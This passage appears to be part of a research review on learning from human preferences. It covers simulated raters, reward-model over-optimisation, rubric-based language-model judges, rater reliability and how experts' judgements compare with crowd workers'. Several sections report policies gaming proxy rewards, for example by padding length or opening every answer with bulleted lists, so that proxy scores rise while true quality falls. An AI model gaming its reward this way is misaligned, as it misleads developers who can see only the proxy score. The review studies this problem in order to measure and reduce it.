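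Muslimani and Taylor also surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half had tested their methods on people other than the authors. Of those that had, only 41% included non-experts, and none described its participants in enough detail to show whom the results might apply to. Half of the studies that gave a sample size had fewer than 20 participants. The survey left out work on language models, so it mainly describes research on robots and games.

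Relying on simulated raters can change which method looks best. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of learning from a fixed collection of robot data. Two worked about as well with simulated labels as with people's, but the third did much worse with simulated labels, so a team with only simulated raters would have underestimated it. An and colleagues concluded that researchers should not treat the two kinds of label as interchangeable.

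Simulated raters are still common in 2026. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used them for seven of the eight simulated datasets in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. For the eighth, which features a one-legged hopping robot, they used people's labels because simulated labels had remained ineffective for the methods they compared, even in large quantities. They don't explain why. The reason may be that a short clip can have a high total reward even if the robot is about to fall over, as with the car speeding towards the wall in the previous section. People who rate this robot are usually told to favour clips in which it keeps its balance.

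The same team also tried its method on a real robot arm, with comparisons from a person. The method spreads a few labels over thousands of unlabelled pairs by finding video clips that look alike. With five comparisons the arm lifted a banana in eight of ten attempts, and with ten comparisons it opened a drawer in seven of ten. A system that used only the labelled pairs succeeded in five of ten attempts at each task. Ten attempts are too few to say how large the advantage is. But the trials do test whether a person's own comparisons are enough for the arm to do the task, which simulated labels can't test, and anyone watching can see whether it succeeded.

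### A reward model in place of people

Most requests to a chatbot have no built-in reward function, so an experimenter who wants a known target has to choose one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) chose a large reward model that OpenAI had trained on raters' choices for InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the true reward. A model used this way is called a gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. Using people instead of the gold model would have been very expensive, because each measurement would have needed many ratings.

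They optimised in two ways. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n selection, leaves the policy unchanged, has it write n answers to each prompt, and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. To measure how far either method had moved from the original policy, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the answers y that the new policy gives

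Here π(y) is the probability that the new policy gives answer y, π₀(y) is the probability that the original policy would have given it, and log is the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is 0 if nothing has changed. If every answer the new policy gives is ten times as likely as it was under the original, the KL divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-n selection, it is log n − (n − 1)/n.

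Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score, measured from its starting level, closely followed these formulas:

Best-of-n selection: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The number a describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and b describes how quickly the benefit shrinks. The team estimated both values from the data separately for each method.

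If a is 1 and b is 0.25 in the formula for best-of-n selection, the gold score is d − 0.25d², which peaks at 1 when d is 2. The KL divergence is then 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. Choosing from about 22,000 answers raises d to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75. With about 24 million answers, d is 4 and the gold score is 0, no better than taking the first answer. This is over-optimisation. The proxy's score keeps rising as the gold score falls, so a developer who could see only the proxy's score would think the answers were still improving.

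With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks when log d equals a/b − 1. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, it peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7 and falls back to 0 when d is 7.4. Gao and colleagues note that this formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

The team settled on the formula for best-of-n selection using values of n up to 1,000, and its predictions held up when they then ran the experiment up to 60,000.

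It may seem natural to blame the fall on random error in the proxy, but random error alone would not produce it. Suppose that the proxy's score for an answer is the gold score plus independent noise, and that both follow a bell curve. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. For each extra point of proxy score, the expected gain in gold score is

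(variance of gold score) / (variance of gold score + variance of noise)

If the variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy's score is real. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy's, but it would never stop rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall they observed to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving the answers.

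Larger proxies and more labels both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. A larger policy began with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance from the original policy. The team also tested a penalty on this distance, like the one used for InstructGPT. It worked like stopping early, and at any distance the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it, although they warn that this may depend on the settings.

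These results concern the gap between a reward model and its source of labels. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is the gap between those labels and what people actually want. In the ibuprofen and warfarin example, if the gold reward model has learned from untrained raters to prefer the friendly, dangerous answer, a proxy that also prefers it is correct by definition, and a policy that recommends ibuprofen gets a high gold score. Real over-optimisation could therefore begin earlier than such an experiment suggests. The gold model and the proxies were also built in the same way from the same family of language models, so the gold model may be easier for a proxy to imitate than a person would be. The general shape of the curve is a more plausible guide to what happens with people than the exact location of its peak.

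Gao and colleagues had no neat formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a policy has M comparisons to learn from and may move a KL divergence of at most K from where it started. They proved that its average improvement is at most

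σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two quantities in the brackets is smaller sets the limit. The part about data rests on a simple idea. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and reveal nothing about the rest, so the policy can't do better than to pick the best relevant answer among those 2M. The best of N draws from a bell curve is on average no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean, which grows very slowly. The practical advice is to let a policy move further as the data grow, roughly in line with log(pM). Less movement wastes data, and more risks over-optimisation.

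If the improvement were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would multiply it by only 1.4. Aouad and colleagues tested this prediction with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons over the same range and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach. The √(log M) formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation when the labels were error-free, and 95 to 96% when they followed the Bradley-Terry model, which changed about a third of them. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M without the square root fitted about as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for this exact formula.

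The theory describes the best result the data allow, but is less informative about how steeply the gold score falls afterwards. The experiments also involved selecting or reweighting existing answers, without training a new policy. Nobody has yet checked the law against human preferences, and Aouad and colleagues list this among the next steps.

### Language models as the source of truth

By 2026 many developers had replaced the reward model with a language-model judge that marks each answer against a rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether using an explicit rubric leaves less room for over-optimisation. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o mini as the judge that supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, two judges marked the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. GPT-4o mini's marks served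 as the proxy score, and marks from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs about 20 times as much, served as the gold score.

On the medical questions, both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell to about 28% by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On the science questions, the gold score fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46%. Yang and colleagues point to generic criteria such as "well-organized", which appear in many of the rubrics. A policy can satisfy that criterion wherever it appears by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted list, whatever the list contains.

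The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points, but some of it may only mean that one judge is more lenient. Yang and colleagues decline to interpret its size because the stronger judge can also be wrong. They argue instead from the direction of the curves. A judge that is always too strict by the same amount lowers the whole curve, but this can't make the curve fall while the other one rises. The stronger judge's errors may still have changed as the answers did. Both judges also used the same rubrics, so the experiment can show that the weaker judge gave undeserved credit, but not that a rubric left out something a patient needed to know.

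To remedy this, the team left a random 30 to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so that no single trick always raised the reward. With half the criteria left out, the largest model's gold score over the last third of training was 2 points higher on the medical questions and 7 points higher on the science questions. The peak score hardly changed, and the science score still fell by 16 points after the peak. A developer who could consult the stronger judge regularly might do about as well by stopping training at the peak.

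Another option is to collect new labels as the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected every comparison for the game Pong at the start, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. Gao and colleagues calculated that if a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal stages and trains a fresh reward model on new labels for each, the gold score should increase by b·d·log k. In the example with a peak of 1.36, four stages would raise the gold score at that distance to about 3.2. This assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up, neither of which Gao and colleagues had tested.

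Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried a version of this for tasks on which expert attention is scarce. A strong language model stood in for the expert and wrote a detailed review and a score for each piece of work. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 reviewed short stories by a small model, Qwen3-8B. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed plans for AI safety experiments by Claude Haiku 4.5. Because a model can score far more work than a human expert, the researchers could first train directly on about 100,000 of its scores to see how much improvement was possible. The stories' scores rose by 39 points out of 100 and the plans' by 18.

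They then tried to achieve the same improvement with fewer expert reviews. When the small model's own judgements supplied the reward, with no help from the expert, over-optimisation set in within a few hundred steps. Stopping at the best point found gave 8% of the possible improvement for the stories and 39% for the plans. Adding the expert's guidance to the judge's prompt raised the figure for the stories to 35% but did not help with the plans. Repeatedly retraining the judge on the expert's latest reviews worked much better. For the stories, it achieved about 80% of the possible improvement with up to 20 times fewer reviews than direct training needed, and all of it with 3 times fewer. For the plans, it achieved all of it with 10 times fewer.

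The written comments made a large difference. Training against a judge that had learned to predict only the expert's scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of every update, even when the judge had as many examples as the most thorough version of the method. A judge that learned from the comments without the scores did as well as one that learned from both. Reviews give at least some reason why one story is better. With only comparisons or scores, a reward model can learn to reward something irrelevant, such as length.

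Because Ye and Benton could consult the expert at any time, they could also test the common shortcut of checking how well a judge's scores correlate with the expert's before training on the judge's scores. Judges with higher correlations usually led to better policies. In later rounds, however, the expert's score sometimes fell even though the correlation was still positive. The correlation is measured on the policy's current answers, and training soon changes them.

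Even in these experiments, the expert's score did not quite capture the whole target preference. When the researchers trained directly on it for long enough, the outputs started to become alike, and they chose by hand where to stop. Apparently they wanted the stories to be varied as well as highly rated. They also acknowledge that a language model is a simplified substitute for a human expert, and they ran each method only once or twice. Using real experts would be expensive, since even the most economical versions of the retraining method started with 3,000 full reviews.

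## Whether ratings are stable and measure one thing

A simulated rater applies the same reward function every time, but a person may answer differently next week, and two people may have different things in mind when answering the same question. Psychologists treat these as separate problems. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what the researcher wants it to measure.

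Ratings must be reliable to measure anything well, but reliable ratings may still measure the wrong thing. Bathroom scales that always read five kilograms too high are reliable but not valid, and raters can err in the same way. For example, a rater without medical training who prefers a friendly but dangerous answer about ibuprofen will probably prefer it again next week.

### How far raters agree

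The simplest check on reliability is how often two raters give the same judgement, but this can mislead when one judgement is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each call 80 of 100 answers safe, and agree on 80 of the 100. If they had handed out their labels at random, both would have said "safe" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of answers and "unsafe" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would have agreed 68% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

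κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This low figure is fair because the raters agreed on only 10 of the 30 answers that at least one of them called unsafe.

Kappa gives little information about raters when nearly every item gets the same label. In a check on the materials for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of items, but the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0.

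Raters who compare two answers shown in random order would agree about 50% of the time by chance. Researchers still quote agreement figures from two early OpenAI projects. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first, which trained models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Raters agreed with one another 72% of the time, researchers with one another 73%, and raters with researchers 77%. These rates correspond to kappas between 0.44 and 0.54. Agreement was about 65% on hard pairs but reached 95% after discussion. Much of the disagreement may therefore have come from details that someone had missed, although people who discuss a case can also persuade each other to agree.

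Raters sometimes disagree about what matters in a summary. In one hard case, a bride-to-be wrote that she dreaded shopping for a dress without her mother and was having trouble with her bridesmaids. One summary covered both subjects but wrongly said that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying in front of her mother-in-law. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second. The instructions called for both accuracy and the essence of the post, but gave no fixed rule for weighing one against the other.

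For the second project, InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues report that the original raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and a second group did so 77.3% of the time. Only the original raters had passed a screening test, so screening raters for skill does not necessarily make them agree more.

Later figures vary widely with the material. In *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data automatically, agreement between people approached 80%, while language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, though the models could share the same mistakes. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 answers, and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), three people judged each of 1,000 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset. Krippendorff's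 alpha, a measure like kappa that allows for more than two raters, was only 0.25. The raters' choices matched the dataset's original labels 59% of the time.

De Langis and colleagues also recorded how the raters read. Raters saw blurred text and moved the mouse over it to reveal a little at a time. They often decided before finishing, and the words they skipped were mostly near the ends of answers, especially answers they rejected. Raters who agreed had read no more of the text than raters who disagreed, so two people could agree about an answer on ibuprofen without either having read a warning in its last line. Using the mouse slowed people down, so they may have skipped more than they normally would.

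Averages are usually much steadier than single judgements. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its ratings into random halves, calculated preferences for ad placements from each half, and found a reliability of about 0.97. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), annotators labelled 400 items from Anthropic's dataset a second time. The number they called unhelpful hardly changed, from 184 to 183, because many of the disagreements cancelled out, but kappa for the individual items was only 0.50. Ratings this stable are good enough for comparing two models on average, but less reassuring for training a reward model, which often gets only one label for each pair.

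### Asking the same person again

When two raters disagree, they may want different things, or one of them may be inconsistent. Researchers can distinguish these cases by asking each rater the same question twice, but they seldom do.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which participants compared two answers to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT. The model wrote one answer after seeing some of the participant's personal information and the other without seeing it. The raters were therefore also the users whose preference was the target.

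Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. When they had first called an answer "much better", they chose it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), against 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it "slightly better". With so few people, this difference could be luck, though it makes sense that strong preferences would last longer. When participants changed their judgement, they may sometimes have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

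The project's own reward model correctly predicted 72.8% of strong preferences among people who were not in its training data. As with InstructGPT's reward models, this accuracy is more impressive when compared with the raters' consistency, since people repeated only 74% of their strong preferences.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a much larger study of moral choices. They analysed responses from 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks and passed every attention check. In each session, participants made 60 choices about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a new order each time so that participants would not recognise the repeats.

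On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were steadiest when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less steady when the facts were evenly divided. At 20%, their answers were about as unstable as those in the chatbot comparisons. Someone who gives their usual answer 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, will match their previous answer 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

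Some people's choices also changed in a consistent direction. Many came to rely on fewer facts, which could mean they had worked out what mattered to them or were tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but the choices look the same in both cases. A researcher would have to ask people for their reasons to tell the two apart.

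### When there may be no preference to measure

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further and argue that some ratings have no preference behind them. They draw on decades of research on opinion surveys, in which people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. They sort ratings into four types:

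| Type | What lies behind the rating | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task requires it | Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same polite greeting | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model | Improve the question; interpret with caution |
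| Measurement artefact | Confusion or careless reading | Scores of 47 and 1 for an answer that only repeats the question | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Scores of 63 and 85 for agreeing with a political statement | Use for training |

They propose four consistency tests to tell these apart. A researcher can show the same item at different times, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the answers, or check whether a person takes a coherent position across items that involve the same value. Basic testing is cheap. If five raters each judge 2,000 items at 50 cents an item, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a bill of $5,000.

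None of these tests can detect a rater who consistently answers a different question. When raters are asked which answer is more helpful, one may look for information, another for emotional support, and a third for something to act on. Each could pass every test, and the average of their ratings would still mix three different qualities. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, or checking statistically whether groups of raters treat particular items differently.

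They applied the first test to PRISM, a public dataset in which people from many countries chatted with language models and scored the answers. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference. Since they looked only at inconsistent ratings, these numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

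The classification also depended heavily on the researchers' own view of what people could plausibly care about. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference that would explain them. A simpler explanation for some of these may be that PRISM participants scored up to four models' answers to the same opening prompt, so a greeting might have scored low beside a warmer one and high beside a worse one.

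To test the effect of rewording, Ghafouri and colleagues used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They picked three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. Raters' scores for the two versions were within 15 points 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

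Two of these pairs show when averaging helps. Both versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software received average scores of about 49, even though 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart, because the individual differences cancelled out. For the reactor pair, 24% of raters gave scores that far apart, but the averages were 80 and 65. One wording sounded worse to people in general, so averaging did not remove the effect. The raters may also have noticed a real difference, since a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

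### Removing noise or removing people

The most striking claim Ghafouri and colleagues make is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. They could not base the filter on repeated items, because nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. They used a ratio instead:

inconsistency = (variance of a person's ratings within a theme) / (variance expected for random sets of that person's ratings)

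A theme is a kind of harm, such as invasion of privacy. A ratio near 1 means a person's ratings of privacy prompts vary as much as their ratings of everything else.

Li and colleagues then simulated small panels by drawing five raters at a time and counting a score above 50 as "harmful". Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of raters gave a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11. The headline figure seems to be the sum of the two, 28 of 150. Removing the inconsistent raters, as a developer would, changed 17 verdicts, or 11%. Some of these would probably have changed with any smaller group of raters, since they deliberately chose many borderline prompts.

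It is also doubtful that the ratio measures noise. Suppose one rater gives 10 to a question about what records schools keep and 90 to a request for a particular pupil's details, while another gives both 90. The first rater's scores vary more within the theme, but that rater may be drawing a finer distinction. The less consistent half also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the results towards permissiveness. But if permissive people are more likely to judge case by case, the filter removes their views along with any noise.

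Li and colleagues found that disagreement about harm is partly systematic. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people lower ones. Such traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% with their interactions, but models that accounted for the individual rater predicted ratings significantly better. Ghafouri and colleagues found that similar traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent. Their filter therefore doesn't single out an obvious demographic group, but it can still remove a set of opinions.

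They leave open whether filtering produces better reward models. Stiennon and colleagues found earlier that dropping raters with low agreement did not help, which gives some reason for doubt. A safer approach is to check whether each rater is consistent on repeated items, since differences of opinion between people can't cause inconsistency there.

A rater's choices may reveal a preference even if they change when an item is repeated. What economists call random-utility models, such as the Bradley-Terry formula, treat each choice as a stable preference plus some random variation. Under such a model, someone who picks answer A 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and a reward model can learn it from enough choices. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. They object that a random-utility model would also infer a preference where none exists, or learn from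 an effect of wording or order that has nothing to do with quality.

It is hard to tell from data whether people have a mild preference in every comparison or a firm preference in only some. People gave the same answer twice in 68% of the chatbot comparisons. As calculated above, this would happen if they had a mild preference in every comparison and followed it 80% of the time. It would also happen if they had a firm preference in 36% of comparisons and chose at random in the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. More ratings would eventually reveal a preference about every pair in the first case, but in the second, people have no preference about almost two-thirds of the pairs. Asking a third time would not distinguish the two explanations, because both predict three identical answers 52% of the time. Their predictions start to differ in the fourth round.

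### What people say they want and what they reward

A developer could also ask people what they value and check whether their ratings match. Chen, Zheng and Zhu did this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) with 1,396 PRISM participants. Before chatting, the participants had rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity. Chen and colleagues compared seven of these priorities with the scores the participants then gave to 29,347 answers from 21 models.

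Length was the feature most closely tied to the scores, though it was not in the survey. Among answers to the same prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale, after adjusting for other features and for the model that wrote it. Scores were also 3.7 points higher for relevance to the prompt and 1.9 points higher for lists and headings, but 2.1 points lower for refusal language. Cautious phrases made almost no difference, although people had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

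This doesn't show that people were wrong about what they value. Cautious phrases were a poor measure of safety because they had little to do with how safe participants judged an answer to be. On average, people who gave a quality higher priority did not reward the text feature meant to represent it. But they did give relatively higher scores to models that other participants had judged strong on that quality. Specific requests were also informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones.

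The reasons people gave for their choices were fairly stable across conversations, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 between two halves of a person's conversations. But these reasons depended much more on how good people thought an answer was than on its measurable features, so a developer could not have used them to learn how much length mattered. Estimates of how much weight each person gave to particular features were very unstable, with an average correlation of 0.02. Chen and colleagues found evidence of lasting differences between people, but about six conversations per person were too few to measure them. Using personal information improved predictions of which answer someone would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of raters in general improved them by 1.11.

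A preference for longer answers can be reasonable, because a longer answer can contain more of what the reader needs. The median PRISM answer was only 57 words long, and people may feel differently about an answer that grows from 500 words to 1,000. When participants compared two answers from the same model later in a conversation, the effect of length fell to 1.8 points.

In a similar case, Stiennon and colleagues found that raters preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the summary published with it, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. The three sentences were about 50% longer, and adjusting for length reduced their score to 5.68, which removes most of the gap. The researchers then read 20 cases in which raters had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of them the published summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that was not in the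 article. The raters had good reasons for their scores, at least in those cases.

The evidence on assertiveness points more clearly to error. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed models to write more or less assertively, then compared the errors that crowd workers and expert annotators found. Crowd workers trusted the assertive answers more and missed more of their factual errors. In the least assertive answers, crowd workers reported more factual errors than in ordinary answers, while experts reported fewer. Experts may have reported fewer partly because these answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, but that can't explain why crowd workers reported more. Crowd workers' ratings of accuracy therefore depended partly on tone.

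## How raters' preferences compare with experts'

A rater who overlooks an error in a confident answer may still choose the same answer as an expert. To find out how often their choices differ, researchers need individual judgements from both raters and experts on the same outputs. Few public datasets provide these. In PRISM, for example, only one participant judged each conversation.

### Different labels, same ranking

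Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reanalysed two datasets that allow raters' preferences to be compared with experts'. The larger, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each comparison. The other, MT-Bench, covers a different set of six models. Its two groups of judges were the people who built the benchmark and experts they had recruited, so both groups were informed.

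A group of only two raters often has no majority. The two experts in MultiPref disagreed on 50.1% of items. Jha therefore focused on items where each group was unanimous, which left 2,885 in MultiPref and 246 in MT-Bench. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these items in MultiPref and 30.5% in MT-Bench, counting cases where one group called a tie. They chose opposite winners on 9.2% and 8.5%, respectively.

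Unanimous items are probably easier than average, so Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum. The figure for all of MultiPref depends on how split votes are counted. The groups choose opposite winners on 2.5% of items if every split counts as a tie, and on 29.8% if a split goes to whichever answer appeared first. The groups disagreed about as often when the two models were far apart in quality as when they were close.

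Some of these reversals would occur even if experts and crowd workers had identical preferences. Suppose all four raters come from one population, and each independently picks the usual favourite 82% of the time. Each pair would be unanimous within itself on (0.82² + 0.18²)² = 50% of items. The pairs would choose opposite winners on 2 × 0.82² × 0.18² = 4.4% of items, which is about 9% of the unanimous ones. Comparing two panels of crowd workers would show how much of the 9.2% is due to expertise, but Jha's analysis doesn't include one. The similar figure for MT-Bench, where both groups were knowledgeable, is another reason not to attribute all the reversals to the crowd workers' lack of training.

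Despite these reversals, experts' and crowd workers' labels ranked the six models in the same order in both datasets. A model's rank depends on its average over thousands of comparisons in MultiPref, and most of the disagreements cancelled out. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points.

Shifts of that size make two neighbouring models swap places only if the difference between the shifts exceeds the gap between the models. Jha estimated that this difference follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. On that estimate, the closest pair in MultiPref, which was 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance of swapping, so the order stayed the same partly by luck.

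A longer ranking has smaller gaps and more pairs that could swap. If p is the chance that one neighbouring pair swaps, and the pairs are independent, the chance of at least one swap among K models is

1 − (1 − p)^(K − 1)

Jha spread different numbers of models evenly over the range of win rates in MultiPref, with these results:

| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance that the ranking changes |
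|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 99.97% |

As a check, Jha repeatedly resampled the real items and found that the two groups' rankings differed 28% of the time, which matches the first row. But that row assumes evenly spaced models, and the real ones were not. With their actual gaps, the formula gives about 61%, so the match is weaker support for the formula than it appears. Even if switching groups moved win rates by only half as much, though, a ranking of twenty evenly spaced models would still change about 99% of the time. Models on public leaderboards are often closer together than those in this calculation.

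A stable ranking is therefore poor evidence that the individual labels are right. A developer finding out which of two models people prefer on average can tolerate many wrong labels if the errors cancel out, but a label used to decide whether a particular answer is safe needs to be right. Jha says individual labels also need to be right for training reward models and checking language-model judges, but tested only the judges, which agreed slightly more often with the crowd workers than with the experts.

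Training a reward model arguably falls between the two. Independent mistakes in its many labels tend to average out, but a consistent difference between crowd workers' and pharmacists' judgements would remain. That difference might not show up in a ranking of six models on general questions.

### Writing and medicine

In creative writing, trained and untrained readers have had opposite preferences. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers, mostly from leading US master's programmes, and three language models imitate the styles of 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. The writers and 516 college graduates with no special training in literature then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own passages.

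In the first round, the models worked only from instructions and sample passages. The odds ratios in the paper imply that the trained writers thought the AI passage better written about 27% of the time, and the general readers about 57%. The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The trained writers chose the resulting AI passages 58% of the time, and the general readers 70%. The gap between the groups shrank from about 30 points to 12 because the passages had changed. A developer who finds that raters and experts agree on one model's outputs therefore can't assume they will agree on the next model's.

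Part of the explanation is that the trained writers disliked clichés, which the extra training largely removed. The two groups also applied different standards when judging which passage was better written. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a companion study in which 131 general readers, explaining their choices, mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow. The writers discussed narrative voice, imagery, sentence structure and the characters' inner lives.

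A publisher might reasonably treat the general readers' preference as the target, because they are closer to the people who buy novels. The trained writers had also written the competing passages, and may have favoured the kind of writing their programmes teach. But the general readers hardly agreed with one another. Their kappa for quality in the first round was 0.08, against 0.41 for the trained writers, so the general readers' average preference is a poor guide to what any one of them would choose.

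The writers' own standard was not entirely settled either. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of them some weeks later and told them when they had preferred a passage by an AI. Many then doubted their judgement, and some began to see the value of writing in the process and intention behind it. If people's preferences change when they learn who wrote a text, those preferences are partly about authorship, which blind comparisons don't measure.

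In medicine, there is a stronger case for treating experts' preferences as the target, at least on accuracy. *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) took 263 questions about inflammatory bowel disease from a book written mainly by specialists and compared the book's answers with ChatGPT's. Three doctors and three patients rated both. The doctors considered the book's answers more accurate, while the patients considered ChatGPT's slightly more accurate. Averaging over all six raters hid this disagreement, giving scores of 4.11 for the book and 4.12 for ChatGPT. The evidence is thin, because the differences were small, the three doctors were among the paper's authors, and the version of ChatGPT dates from 2023.

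*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models, including ChatGPT-5, on 30 medical questions that people had posted online. Five physicians' ratings distinguished between the models. Ten laypeople rated all three favourably and about equally, and on some measures their ratings tended to fall as the physicians' rose. The two groups scored different qualities, such as accuracy and potential harm for the physicians, and trustworthiness, clarity and how easy the advice was to act on for the laypeople. Even so, a developer could not have learned from the laypeople's ratings alone which model the physicians thought best.

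Raters and experts sometimes agree. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026) asked 36 doctors, nurses and community health workers in Lagos to answer 15 questions, mostly about pregnancy, newborn babies and contraception, once with their usual resources and once with help from ChatGPT. Four clinicians rated the assisted answers higher on every measure, including accuracy and safety. Eight women without clinical training also preferred them, finding them more caring, more trustworthy and easier to understand. When one set of answers is better in most respects, experts and other raters can both prefer it for different reasons.

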